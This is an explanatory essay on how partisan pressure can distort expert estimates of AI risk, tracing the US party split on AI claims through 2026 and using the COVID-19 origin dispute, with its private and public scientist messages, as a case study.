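# Keeping Expert Estimates of AI Risk Honest Under Partisan Pressure

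## How claims about AI risk acquired party labels

Estimates of AI risk describe how likely artificial intelligence is to cause serious harm, from lost jobs to human extinction. Academic researchers, forecasters and employees of AI companies produce them, often as probabilities, and legislators use them when deciding what to require of the companies. The estimates that matter most concern events that have never happened, such as an AI system permanently escaping human control. Because there are no past cases to check them against, these estimates rest mostly on expert judgment, which is open to pressure. That pressure grew in the United States between 2024 and the end of 2026, as politicians of the two main parties took opposing positions on several claims about AI.

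A claim carries a party label when the public associates it with one party or faction. The label has no bearing on whether the claim is true, but it can damage calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. When a well-calibrated expert gives each of many events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. Experts can lose calibration by shading, which means stating an estimate higher or lower than the one they hold because of how people will receive it. A forecaster who privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% might say 3% to avoid sounding like an activist, or 25% to help a bill pass. Self-censorship means leaving a view unstated, or a question unstudied, to avoid a penalty. It is harder to notice than shading because it leaves no wrong number for anyone to correct.

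### Where politics enters expert work

Politics can affect an expert's work at four points: the choice of question, the analysis of the data, the expert's own belief, and the public statement. A labor economist who wonders whether AI destroys jobs may never start the study, because either answer would help one side in a fight over a bill. If she does start, she has to decide which occupations count as exposed to AI and which years to compare, and she may stop trying alternatives once she gets results her colleagues would like. She may judge other people's findings by who endorses them, and end up sincerely believing a biased estimate. Or she may reach a sound estimate and tell a reporter something milder.

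These distortions need different remedies. An anonymous survey can recover an expert's real view if only her public statement is off, but if her belief itself has changed, she will give the same answer in private. A survey also can't recover the results of a study that was never run.

*Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), by the economist Timur Kuran, is the best-known account of how social pressure affects public statements. Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants or thinks because of perceived social pressure. In Kuran's model, a speaker weighs the statement's effect on the collective decision, the rewards and penalties from other people, and the satisfaction of speaking honestly. A single voice rarely changes the decision, so the penalties often determine what the speaker says. Listeners then take these public statements as evidence of what informed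 people think and adjust their own views, which spreads the distortion. The process can also reverse quickly, because each person who speaks up makes it less risky for the next. Kuran explains the suddenness of the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe this way. For AI risk, this implies that a visible consensus among experts, whether alarmed or relaxed, is weaker evidence for an outsider when experts are penalized for dissenting.

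The legal scholar Dan Kahan uses "identity-protective reasoning" to mean the tendency to assess evidence in whatever way keeps a person in good standing with their group. In the best-known experiment, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), Kahan and three colleagues showed 1,111 American adults a table of four numbers. In one version, 223 users of a skin cream improved and 75 got worse, while 107 non-users improved and 21 got worse. More users than non-users improved, but the ratios of improved to worse (about 3 to 1 with the cream, 5 to 1 without) show that patients did better without it. Another version presented the same kind of table as crime figures for cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People with strong number skills did better on the skin cream version. On the handgun version, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their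 politics, so liberals and conservatives differed most among the most numerate. If the result carried over to experts, their skill would not protect them from this bias and might even make it worse.

Later work has weakened that reading. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 on a larger scale, with an analysis plan fixed beforehand. They again found that people lean toward the answer their side would like, but found no good evidence that the lean grows with numeracy in the way Kahan had predicted. In 2020, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had raised a different problem, which is that partisans differ in their existing beliefs as well as their loyalties. Someone who has long thought that gun bans reduce crime has an ordinary reason to distrust a table showing the opposite. Partisans fairly clearly read the same data differently, but it is much less certain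 that loyalty is the cause or that intelligence widens the difference. The subjects were also members of the public rather than specialists working in their own field.

### From a joint task force to a party split

*How new issues become polarized*, an academic study of AI policymaking, describes an early period of bipartisanship in Congress between 2017 and 2022, when members of both parties joined new AI caucuses and shared a sense of urgency. According to the study, this bipartisanship weakened as AI became tied to issues already associated with one party, lobbying grew more coordinated, and agreement on soft measures gave way to disputes over stronger ones.

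Cooperation between the parties lasted into 2024, when House leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats. The task force published a 253-page report with 85 recommendations, according to the Washington news outlet NOTUS, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, recalled that all 24 members had co-sponsored them. Both parties also had skeptics. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a Politico article from the task force's first months, reported that the Republican chair, Jay Obernolte, saw growing skepticism among lawmakers about whether the most advanced models were really so dangerous. The Democratic co-chair, Ted Lieu, wanted to know what specific harm a law would prevent before he would write one. In 2024, a researcher could therefore argue that the danger was large or small without sounding like either party.

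The phrase "AI safety" was already politically contested, though over a different claim. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* recounted in June 2024 that researchers first used the phrase for the fear that an advanced AI might turn on humanity. It later came to cover biased algorithms, and then the filters that stop chatbots from producing lies and hate speech. Many on the right saw those filters as "woke" censorship, and Elon Musk led an effort to redefine safety as removing them. That dispute was separate from whether people can control a powerful AI system. But because one phrase covered both subjects, an expert could sound partisan while making a claim that neither party had adopted. In 2025 the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute.

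As late as January 2026, party still predicted little about how seriously members of Congress took AI. In *What Washington says about AGI*, Roe (2026) used one language model to collect every member's public statements and another to score them, then plotted the scores against ideology. Few members had said anything that took artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) seriously, and those few did not cluster on one side. Scores on existential risk did differ by party at the extremes of the scale, under a heading listed in the post's audio edition as "Existential risk is partisan at the tails" (LessWrong (Curated & Popular), 2026). Roe warned that such scoring is subjective and noisy, and that much of the code was improvised with AI.

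Later in 2026 Anusha Mathur of NOTUS sorted members of Congress by hand into three groups, generally positive toward AI, generally critical, or mixed, based on their public statements and sponsored bills. Mathur found enough material to classify 256 members, a little under half of Congress, though the article's party totals (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents) add up to 255. Mathur rated nearly 70% of the Republicans as positive and less than 15% as critical. Among Democrats, nearly 60% were critical and less than 15% positive.

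Mathur also emailed every member to ask whether their placement was right. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. Mathur moved a dozen Democrats out of the critical camp after their offices objected, while only one Republican office asked for a change, to make its member more positive. Before those corrections, the share of Democrats in the critical camp must have been about two thirds, close to a mirror image of the Republican share. Dave Min of California had warned at a roundtable that neglecting the problems AI creates could end in a revolution. After the email, he sent a statement that opened by mentioning exciting innovation, and Mathur reclassified him as mixed. Perhaps the second statement was the fuller account of his views, or perhaps he was adjusting to a new audience, and counting public statements can't show which.

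The camps also combine beliefs about the world with preferences about law, which is a bigger limit for anyone interested in risk estimates. Mathur's example of a positive record was an article by Mike Lee of Utah calling for faster permits for AI infrastructure, and the example of a critical one was a privacy warning from Ron Wyden of Oregon. Neither implies any particular probability that AI will escape control. A rival tally, in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), rated every sitting member from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster) on five subjects. The party averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They were far apart only on data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. These averages may include many members who have said little, which would pull the parties together, so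 the scorecard does not refute NOTUS. But it suggests that the split NOTUS found owes more to data centers than to disagreement about danger.

### September 2026

In September the dispute expanded to include the danger itself. On September 3 Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He was the first prominent American politician to do so, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The following week insiders at the AI company Anthropic warned publicly that AI could end humanity, and Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that House Democrats were calling for urgent action. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing the most advanced AI work, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI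 made similar calls.

President Trump responded to the warnings on September 13. *Washington's AI paralysis*, an Axios report (Basu, 2026), quotes him blaming them on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen." He added that whoever wins AI wins. His claim that these things "won't happen" is an extreme factual forecast, since it gives them a probability of roughly zero. Because he heads a party, the claim did more than any bill to give the opposite forecast a party label.

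David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied that if OpenAI and Anthropic truly think the frontier is moving too fast, they can slow themselves down without using Washington to hold back their competitors. This is an argument about policy that also hints at a motive. It has some force as a test of sincerity, because people who believe in a danger usually act on it. But a company could believe its own warning and still expect that stopping alone would only give a rival the lead. Either way, the companies' sincerity doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Basu reports that other allies of the president went further and saw the alarms as a cynical ploy by the leading companies to lock in favorable regulation. House Speaker Mike Johnson repeated Sacks's point and rejected an emergency moratorium, though he also wanted the president, congressional leaders and company heads to meet on safety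 as soon as possible.

Democrats agreed that the issue was urgent but on little else. Sanders and Greg Casar of Texas wanted the ban, a pause on advanced development, and prison terms of up to 20 years for violators. Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked for a select committee with subpoena power, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland asked for federal safety reviews of OpenAI's models. Some of the sharpest criticism of the party's left had come from other Democrats. In March, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called a moratorium on new data centers "idiocy," according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026). Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed the moratorium.

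Several Republicans declined to follow the president. Josh Hawley of Missouri opened an investigation into AI's "existential risk". He also pressed for a vote on an AI bill he had written with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that development must slow down. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, worked with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a narrower plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. In the House, the North Carolina Republican Pat Harrigan joined the California Democrat George Whitesides on a bill to track how well AI systems can do AI research unaided. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a statement from Whitesides'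 office, presented the bill as a safeguard against superintelligence. At an earlier House hearing, described in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, the Democrat Jill Tokuda spoke of superintelligence as an existential threat, and the Republican Dusty Johnson said the testimony had probably scared many of his colleagues.

Alliances outside Congress were also politically mixed. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its coalition partners wrote to Senate leaders that the most advanced AI systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" (ARI 2026). The signers include AI safety groups, Consumer Reports, the progressive Demand Progress Action and the conservative-leaning Institute for Family Studies.

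### What voters think

The public divides less than Congress does, but how much less depends on the question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in a September poll of 2,140 adults thought AI was moving too quickly. That gap is 22 points, compared with roughly 45 points in the NOTUS figures for members of Congress critical of AI. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, with similar shares in each party. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the Associated Press story on the same poll, adds that Republicans cared more about growth and competition with China, and Democrats more about the environment.

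Agreement on human control is easy, however, because hardly anyone favors the alternative. The parties differ on the size of the danger, which is closer to what an expert has to estimate. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Respondents answered in the week after Trump's remarks in Ireland, but one poll cannot show whether Republicans were following him or already held that view.

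Neither party had a clear advantage on AI as a whole. In a New York Times/Siena poll, 42% of voters trusted Republicans with AI and 40% trusted Democrats, a difference that Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, notes is within the margin of error. In Labow's survey, which offered "neither party" as an answer, 39% chose it.

### The midterm elections

On November 3 Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. By November 22 they had 56 Senate seats and at least 258 House seats, a gain of 44, with four House races still open, according to the Associated Press report *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (ABC News, 2026). The report attributes the result to anger over prices and the Iran war and to concern about corruption, and does not list AI as a cause.

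Others gave AI a larger role in the election. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, in whose own survey AI ranked last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. Both results can be right, because many people will call an issue major when an interviewer asks about it directly, but few will pick it from a list that also contains the cost of living. The 1% figure is the better guide to what decided the election.

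Claims that voters punished politicians friendly to the AI industry need similar care. Newsweek reported the next day that 13 of the 15 House Republicans then known to have lost had pro-AI scores. But if nearly 70% of Republicans in Congress are positive toward AI, as NOTUS found, a random 15 would include about ten or eleven such members. The comparison is rough because the two scales differ, but it suggests that support for AI explains little of the pattern. Gage makes the same point about two campaign groups hostile to the industry. All of their targets lost, but most were Republicans in a wave year.

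The local votes are better evidence because each was on a single question. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 ballot contests over data centers. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, whom Mills also quotes, saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted. Party predicts a legislator's position on the issue better than any other factor, but the issue had almost no party label among people living near the sites.

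The election results may still harden the party labels in Washington. Rogers lost in Michigan. A campaign network that Anthropic helped to fund backed candidates of both parties who favored AI safety rules, and Gage records that its Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost. That will leave fewer Republicans in Washington in January who might have kept the warnings from sounding Democratic. The warnings themselves have become common. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counts 42 senators and 120 representatives in the next Congress who have made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. The Senate figure is more reliable because Claude, an AI model, did the first grading, and Amram then checked nearly all the senators but fewer of the House members.

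### Separating the claims from the policies

"AI risk" covers several factual claims, and people tend to pair each one with a policy that does not follow from it. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may oppose a pause because China would not join it, while someone who gives it one chance in a thousand may favor compulsory testing because testing costs little. Ordinary people draw this distinction easily. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents split over whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries.

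The same goes for nearer harms. Chellie Pingree, a Maine Democrat, told NOTUS that constituents who lose their jobs to AI will demand to know what she is doing about it, but AI executives have warned of job losses too, and a remedy such as retraining has to be justified separately. The parties also disagree about whether data centers raise electricity bills, which utility records could help to settle. Democrats linked data centers to higher bills during the campaign season, and Sherrod Brown won back an Ohio Senate seat with advertisements against data center subsidies. Alan Armstrong, an Oklahoma Republican, told NOTUS that some Democrats were "convincing themselves" of the link. Yet Brown's Republican opponent, Jon Husted, had sponsored a bill to keep households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers require.

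The claim that AI is hype has no party label. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, dismissed urgent talk of controlling superhuman AI, arguing that nobody had a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. Trump spoke of winning AI and Sanders of banning it, but both assumed that the technology is powerful. The strength of each label below is a judgment based on the polls, counts and statements above.

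| Factual claim | Who advances it | Party label, December 2026 | Policy that often travels with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause human extinction | Anthropic insiders, Sanders, Van Hollen; Hawley is investigating it | Moderate, Democratic; firmer since Trump's dismissal | Pause on advanced AI, ban on superintelligence |
| Developers could lose control of advanced AI | Casar, Whitesides and Tokuda (D); Harrigan (R) | Weak | Monitoring of AI that does AI research, compulsory tests |
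| AI will eliminate many jobs | AI executives, Pingree, workers of both parties | Weak, leaning Democratic | Retraining, rules on AI-related layoffs |
| Data centers raise bills and strain water supplies | Many Democrats in Congress, local voters of both parties | Firm and Democratic in Congress, nearly absent in local votes | Building moratoria, protection for ratepayers |
| AI companies exaggerate the danger to gain favorable rules | Trump's accelerationist allies, including venture capitalists | Moderate, Republican, centered on Trump's circle | No new federal limits; companies slow themselves |
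| AI is mostly hype | Some researchers, such as LeCun in 2024 | None | No special rules for advanced models |

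## Telling political pressure from new evidence: the origin of COVID-19

Outsiders struggle to tell whether evidence or pressure changed an expert's estimate, partly because they seldom know what the expert thought in private. The dispute over where COVID-19 came from is an exception because congressional investigators have published many private messages among the scientists who wrote the most influential early paper on the subject. Anyone can compare what those scientists told each other with what they told the public, sometimes on the same day.

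The virus, SARS-CoV-2, first spread in the Chinese city of Wuhan in late 2019. One explanation is that it passed from bats to people, probably through another animal in the wildlife trade. The other involves a laboratory, usually the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which holds one of the world's largest collections of coronaviruses. "Lab leak" can mean three different events. Researchers may have deliberately altered the virus's genes, or they may have unintentionally changed it by growing it repeatedly in cells or animals (called passage). Or a worker may have caught an unaltered wild virus from a sample. Evidence against one doesn't necessarily count against the others, and much of the trouble in this episode came from treating them as a single claim.

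Four questions help diagnose a change of view like the one these scientists made. Did the evidence change? Did the shift come before or after the claim became associated with a party? Did people's private views differ from their public ones at the same time? What motives did they state?

### The paper and the private messages

On March 17, 2020, *Nature Medicine* published *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2*, a short article by five virologists (Andersen, Rambaut and colleagues, 2020). They compared the virus's genome with those of its relatives and concluded that nobody had purposefully manipulated it. They conceded that it was impossible for now to prove or disprove the other theories, and that more data could shift the balance of evidence. The article's best-known sentence came between these two caveats: "we do not believe that any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible." A month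 later Anthony Fauci, then the government's best-known infectious disease official, cited the paper from the White House podium. By July 2023 readers had opened it more than five million times, according to The Nation.

House Republicans released a first set of the authors' messages in July 2023. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, the Republican chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, released more on July 21, 2026 (Senator Rand Paul's office, *Featured Files*, 2026). Nearly everyone who has presented these messages has a stake in them. Paul has fought with Fauci for years, and on August 6 his committee voted to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress for refusing to answer questions (Senator Rand Paul's office, 2026). U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group hostile to the paper, published a *Visual timeline* that sets private remarks beside public ones. House Democrats published their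 own report in 2023, which cleared Fauci of any cover-up.

Where the original messages are public, they are a better guide than anyone's summary, because a summary can leave out relevant remarks. Pielke's *We Just Need to Re-Convince Ourselves It's Coincidence* quotes the lead author, Kristian Andersen, writing in June 2020 that the group had no hard evidence either way. It omits Andersen's remark of the same afternoon that he "still believe[d] this is a natural virus."

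| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 30, 2020 | Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, points out at a hearing that Wuhan has a high-security virus laboratory |
| January 31 to February 2 | Andersen tells Fauci that parts of the genome may be engineered; scientists and research funders hold a conference call; Andersen writes privately that an accidental escape is highly likely |
| February 16 to 17 | Cotton raises the laboratory again on Fox News; the authors post a first version of "Proximal Origin" |
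| February 19 | The Lancet publishes a letter in which 27 scientists condemn "conspiracy theories" about the origin |
| March 17 | Nature Medicine publishes "Proximal Origin" |
| April 30 | President Trump says he has seen evidence that the virus came from the Wuhan laboratory |
| June 11 | Andersen and his co-author Edward Holmes exchange private odds |
| May 14, 2021 | Science publishes a letter in which 18 scientists call both explanations viable |
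| September 21, 2021 | The authors discuss a leaked grant proposal involving the Wuhan institute |
| July 2023 | A House subcommittee releases messages and questions two of the authors under oath |
| July 21, 2026 | Paul releases further messages |

### Thirty percent in private

The odds come from a long exchange in the files that Senator Rand Paul's office released. On June 11, 2020, Andersen told his co-authors that "smoking(ish) guns" were making him uncomfortable. Most concerned the furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the spike protein that an enzyme in human cells can cut. The cut helps the virus enter the cell. The closest known relatives of SARS-CoV-2 lack this site. Andersen had just realized that earlier experimenters had inserted one into the original SARS virus at exactly the same position, though with a different sequence. He had also learned that a cow coronavirus had gained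 one in a laboratory culture.

Two of the paper's own arguments had also weakened. It had relied on the difficulty of manipulating such a virus, but another team had since built a system for doing so in under two weeks. It had also argued that sugar molecules on the spike formed a shield, which suggested that the virus had evolved against an immune system. By June, Andersen thought there was no such shield. He wrote that the paper had been "pretty strong" and that he now had less confidence in it. Holmes disagreed. He thought the evidence against a lab escape had grown since they wrote the paper, and complained that they were going round in circles.

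After they talked on a video call, Andersen posted 80/20 for Holmes and 70/30 for himself. Twenty minutes later Holmes changed his to 90/10, adding "I think." The label on Andersen's line is garbled in the released file, but it starts with a picture of a bat, and the rest of the conversation leaves little doubt that the larger number stood for a natural origin. So Andersen gave a laboratory origin a 30% chance, and Holmes gave it 20% and then 10%. An ordinary reader would not take "not plausible" to mean a 30% chance.

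*New Doc Drop*, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's press release accompanying the messages, presents the odds as contradicting the paper's assertion that there was "no way" anyone had manipulated the virus. But "no way" is Andersen's later paraphrase and does not appear in the paper. The odds also seem to cover every kind of laboratory accident, and they date from three months after publication. In the same thread, Andersen recalled that he was "highly skewed" toward a natural origin while writing.

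Likelihood ratios can help us judge whether an honest change of mind could explain the gap. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose that "not plausible" meant 5% in March, or odds of 1 to 19. To reach 30%, or 3 to 7, Andersen needed evidence about eight times more probable under a laboratory origin than under a natural one. His list doesn't look that strong, and he said himself that the details of the furin site could "go both ways." Either he moved a long way on modest evidence, or his estimate in March was already well above 5%. But these were rough numbers. Holmes's move from 20% to 10% implies a ratio of more than two in the other direction, though nothing new had appeared in the thread in those twenty minutes. The estimates show that both men took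 the possibility seriously in June, but they are too rough for a finer comparison with March.

### New evidence in February 2020

The bigger change had come earlier. On January 31, Andersen wrote to Fauci that he and three colleagues found the genome inconsistent with expectations from evolutionary theory. The next day Jeremy Farrar, then head of the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, organized a conference call that included Fauci and Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In a private chat after the call, Andersen called a lab escape "so friggin' likely" because the Wuhan institute was already doing this type of work. Robert Garry, a co-author, could not see how the furin site could have been inserted so neatly in nature. Six weeks later, they had rejected every laboratory scenario.

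Andersen and Garry gave their explanation under oath at a hearing of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic, *Investigating the Proximal Origin of a Cover Up* (2023). Andersen testified that he had started with the hypothesis of an engineered virus and then tried to disprove it, which is how science is supposed to work. This was how he explained an email saying that the group was trying to disprove any type of lab theory. He recalled Fauci telling him that if he thought the virus came from a laboratory, he should write a paper about it. He added that 45 days separated the call from the paper, not the three a Republican member had implied. The Australian Academy of Science defended the authors similarly. In a statement that U.S. Right to Know quotes, it objected to people who pick sentences out of email threads and presume that pressure, rather than evidence, explains any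 change.

New evidence arrived in February, when Chinese researchers reported coronaviruses in pangolins, scaly mammals that smugglers sell for meat and medicine. One of these viruses had the same six key amino acids as SARS-CoV-2 in the part of the spike that binds to human cells. Some people had suspected that this part was engineered, so finding the same amino acids in a wild animal's virus was a good reason to consider engineering less likely.

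The pangolin data gave a much weaker reason to dismiss the other kinds of leak. If a worker had caught an unaltered wild virus from a sample, the virus's features would also have turned up in wild relatives, so for that scenario the likelihood ratio is close to one. The pangolin viruses also lacked the furin site, the feature that had worried Andersen most. "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2" acknowledged this and argued that more distant coronaviruses have such sites and that flu viruses acquire them in crowded poultry. Those points make a natural origin credible, but they don't make an accident implausible. Andrew Rambaut, one of Andersen's coauthors, had written on February 2 that they could not possibly distinguish natural evolution from escape. According to U.S. Right to Know, he and Andersen were still undecided two days after they received the pangolin sequence.

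So the evidence explains why the authors dropped the idea that the virus was engineered, but not why they dismissed "any type" of laboratory scenario. In his testimony, Garry also relied on findings about a Wuhan animal market. Those findings may well support his conclusion, but they came after March 2020 and could not have justified anyone's confidence at the time.

### The date of the party label

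The shift mostly came before the laboratory explanation had a strong party label, which suggests that partisanship didn't cause it. Cotton had mentioned the laboratory in January, but his remarks drew wide attention only after his Fox News interview in mid-February. Science Feedback's *Did the COVID-19 virus originate from a lab or nature* recounts that cruder stories about a man-made virus were spreading at the same time on sites such as Infowars, and that the New York Post ran one on February 22. Trump was not yet involved. At the 2023 hearing, the Democrat Jamie Raskin reminded Republicans that the president had spent the early weeks praising China's handling of the outbreak. The party label became strong in late April, after Trump endorsed the laboratory explanation.

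Andersen had begun to change his public position by February 4, when he advised the National Academies of Sciences to argue more forcefully against theories that someone had engineered the virus. The first version of "Proximal Origin" appeared at almost the same time as the Fox interview, and the final version appeared six weeks before Trump's endorsement. The paper is therefore poor evidence that American partisanship distorts expert judgment, though people often cite it that way. It may still be evidence of other kinds of pressure.

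The treatment of other scientists after April fits a partisan explanation better, but the dates need checking there too. Nikolai Petrovsky, an Australian immunologist, had modeled how well the virus attached to human cells and found the fit suspiciously good. InSight+, the Medical Journal of Australia's magazine, reports that the preprint server bioRxiv refused his team's paper. Petrovsky blames the hostile climate on Trump's statement, which he believes led left-wing media to treat the idea of a lab origin as a conspiracy theory. But bioRxiv's co-founder, John Inglis, traced the server's refusal of such papers to a January 31 preprint that reported an "uncanny similarity" between the virus and HIV. Its authors withdrew it within days. If Inglis is right, the server adopted its rule because of bad science, before Trump's statement.

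The letter in Science is a better case. In May 2021, 18 scientists, including the microbiologist David Relman and the molecular biologist Alina Chan, wrote that a lab accident and a natural spillover both remained viable and deserved a proper investigation. Nobody had found decisive new evidence about the virus in the preceding months, but Trump had left office in January, which is consistent with scientists having kept quiet to avoid being associated with him. Another trigger was that a team the World Health Organization (WHO) sent to Wuhan had concluded in February that a lab leak was too unlikely to pursue, and the WHO's director general then disowned that conclusion. Scientists could now object to a weak investigation without seeming to side with anyone in Washington.

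### Private and public statements side by side

A scientist whose stated view changes between February and March may have learned something new. A public-private gap, in which a scientist says one thing in public and another to colleagues at the same time, is harder to explain innocently. The messages contain several possible examples, some stronger than others.

On February 2, Andersen told his co-authors that accidental escape was "not some fringe theory." Two days later, in his advice to the National Academies, he used the words "crackpot" and "fringe" for claims that someone had engineered the virus as a weapon or for research. He could reply that his first statement was about escape and his second was about engineering. But he had also just told his colleagues that the furin site was very hard to explain, and that engineering would be impossible to prove except in the simplest case.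 If so, he could not rule out engineering. On the day the preprint appeared, he wrote that Cotton "isn't totally wrong."

The public wording also became firmer during journal editing and in a press release. U.S. Right to Know reports that an earlier draft called a laboratory origin "not necessary" to explain the virus, while the published version called it "not plausible," and links the change to journal editors who wanted a more conclusive statement. According to The Intercept (2023), Andersen had already accepted a change from "unlikely" to "improbable" elsewhere in the text. The press release from Andersen's institute went further than the paper. In Scripps Research's *The COVID-19 coronavirus epidemic has a natural origin, scientists say* (2020), Andersen declared that "we can firmly determine" that the virus arose naturally, without mentioning in that sentence the other possible origins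 that nobody could disprove. Editors and press officers push for firmer wording whatever the politics of the subject, but this still distorts the estimate that readers get.

Public's *Top Scientists Misled Congress About Covid Origins* published a mid-April message in which Andersen told his co-authors that he was "still not fully convinced that no culture was involved." In 2023 he testified in writing that by the time the final paper appeared, he no longer believed a culturing scenario was plausible. These statements come closest to contradicting each other directly, although "not fully convinced" could mean almost any probability. Andersen's private remarks also varied. On May 6, in a message that Pielke quotes, he assured the others that their conclusions were solid, but six days later he was worrying about cell culture again.

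The clearest case of self-censorship concerned a plan to collect vast numbers of wild viruses and test which could infect people. On May 23, 2020, Holmes argued to his co-authors that the plan would amount to hundreds of thousands of dangerous experiments and was now an unacceptable risk, even if SARS-CoV-2 had not come from a laboratory. Garry thought the point needed to "see the light of day." Holmes wondered how to make it "without encouraging the lab escape crowd," and Andersen answered that this was why he had kept quiet. None of them doubted the warning, but they held back, at least for the moment, because of who would use it.

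The messages of September 2021 are more ambiguous than their reputation suggests. Journalists and online investigators had just published a 2018 grant proposal called DEFUSE, in which the Wuhan institute's American partner, EcoHealth Alliance, described plans to study furin sites in bat coronaviruses. Holmes called the coincidence "very striking," but noted that there was still no evidence that the laboratory had ever held the virus. Rambaut wrote that they needed to "re-convince ourselves it is coincidence," which sounds as if he was looking for a comfortable answer. But minutes earlier he had argued that they should say so if they found anything suspicious. Andersen wanted the analysis done whatever it showed, and they then spent the day comparing genomes.

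During the same exchange, Rambaut suggested staying off email, or carefully curating some messages for anyone who filed a public-records request. The Nation reports that David Morens, a deputy of Fauci's, used a private account for a similar purpose. Habits like these make it much harder to detect a gap between what experts say in public and in private, so an outsider who finds no private doubts should first check whether the private discussions were recorded.

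### What people said about their motives

Of the motives that could have led experts to shade their statements, concern about accusing China is the best documented. On February 2, Rambaut told his co-authors about the "shit show that would happen if anyone serious accused the Chinese" of even an accidental release. Given the lack of evidence of engineering, he proposed that they content themselves with ascribing the virus to natural processes. Andersen agreed, though he added that he hated seeing politics injected into science. At about the same time, Collins worried about harm to "international harmony," in a message that the Republican James Comer quoted at the 2023 hearing. Rambaut later told the New York Times that he had only meant that nobody should accuse people without evidence. That is a fair principle and part of what he wrote, but he also gave the diplomatic consequences as a reason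 while the group was choosing its position.

Some scientists may have wanted to protect colleagues or their own field. In a message of May 1, 2020, that Pielke quotes, Holmes wrote that the paper had done Ralph Baric "a MASSIVE favour." Baric, an American coronavirus researcher, had collaborated with the Wuhan institute, and Holmes thought he would otherwise have been a target. The message shows that the authors noticed this benefit afterwards, but not that they wrote the paper to provide it. Baric himself signed the Science letter a year later. The Lancet letter gives more reason for suspicion, because Peter Daszak, the president of EcoHealth Alliance, reportedly wrote the first draft. Two of the signatories later backed away from parts of it. Charles Calisher told InSight+ that the phrase about conspiracy theories was over the top, and Stanley Perlman said that the letter was mainly about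 engineering, though its text doesn't make that distinction. Petrovsky felt that it was aimed at people like him.

The evidence that scientists feared association with Trump is a different sort of testimony, in which people describe other scientists' fear rather than admit to their own. TheBlaze's *Harvard scientist says experts denied Wuhan lab leak theory* quotes Chan's 2021 remark to NBC News that it had been "scarier to be associated with Trump and to become a tool for racists." In The Washington Post's *Scientists battle over the ultimate origin story*, Relman similarly said that scientists hesitated to voice openness to a theory so closely tied to Trump and his allies. Both accounts are credible, but they came a year later, from people who had campaigned for an investigation that few colleagues had joined. Relman himself published an essay in late 2020 that treated a laboratory origin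 as a live possibility, but he declined an interview about it with Fox News host Laura Ingraham's program.

Chan put Trump and racism in the same sentence, but they are separate reasons for a scientist to stay silent. Attacks on Asian Americans were rising in 2020, and a scientist could stay silent to avoid encouraging them without caring about being taken for a Republican. Anonymity removes the risk to a scientist's reputation, but it doesn't help someone who fears what others will do with the statement, because a racist campaign can use an anonymous estimate just as well as a signed one.

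Some of the reluctance had little to do with politics. Rasmus Nielsen, an evolutionary biologist who also signed the Science letter, told InSight+ that the lab leak idea had become associated with "very, very, very shoddy science," such as the HIV preprint. Ordinary professional caution would keep scientists away from that. Chan thought that established scientists faced more career risk than a junior researcher like her, because they had laboratories and staff to support.

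Defenders of a natural origin also came under pressure, and in 2023 they faced hostile questions in Congress. Andersen testified that he had received death threats and found his name on online "kill lists," and that a young scientist watching this might avoid the field. If pressure may have kept some scientists quiet about a laboratory origin in 2020, it may also have kept others quiet about a market origin since then.

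### Where the origin question stands

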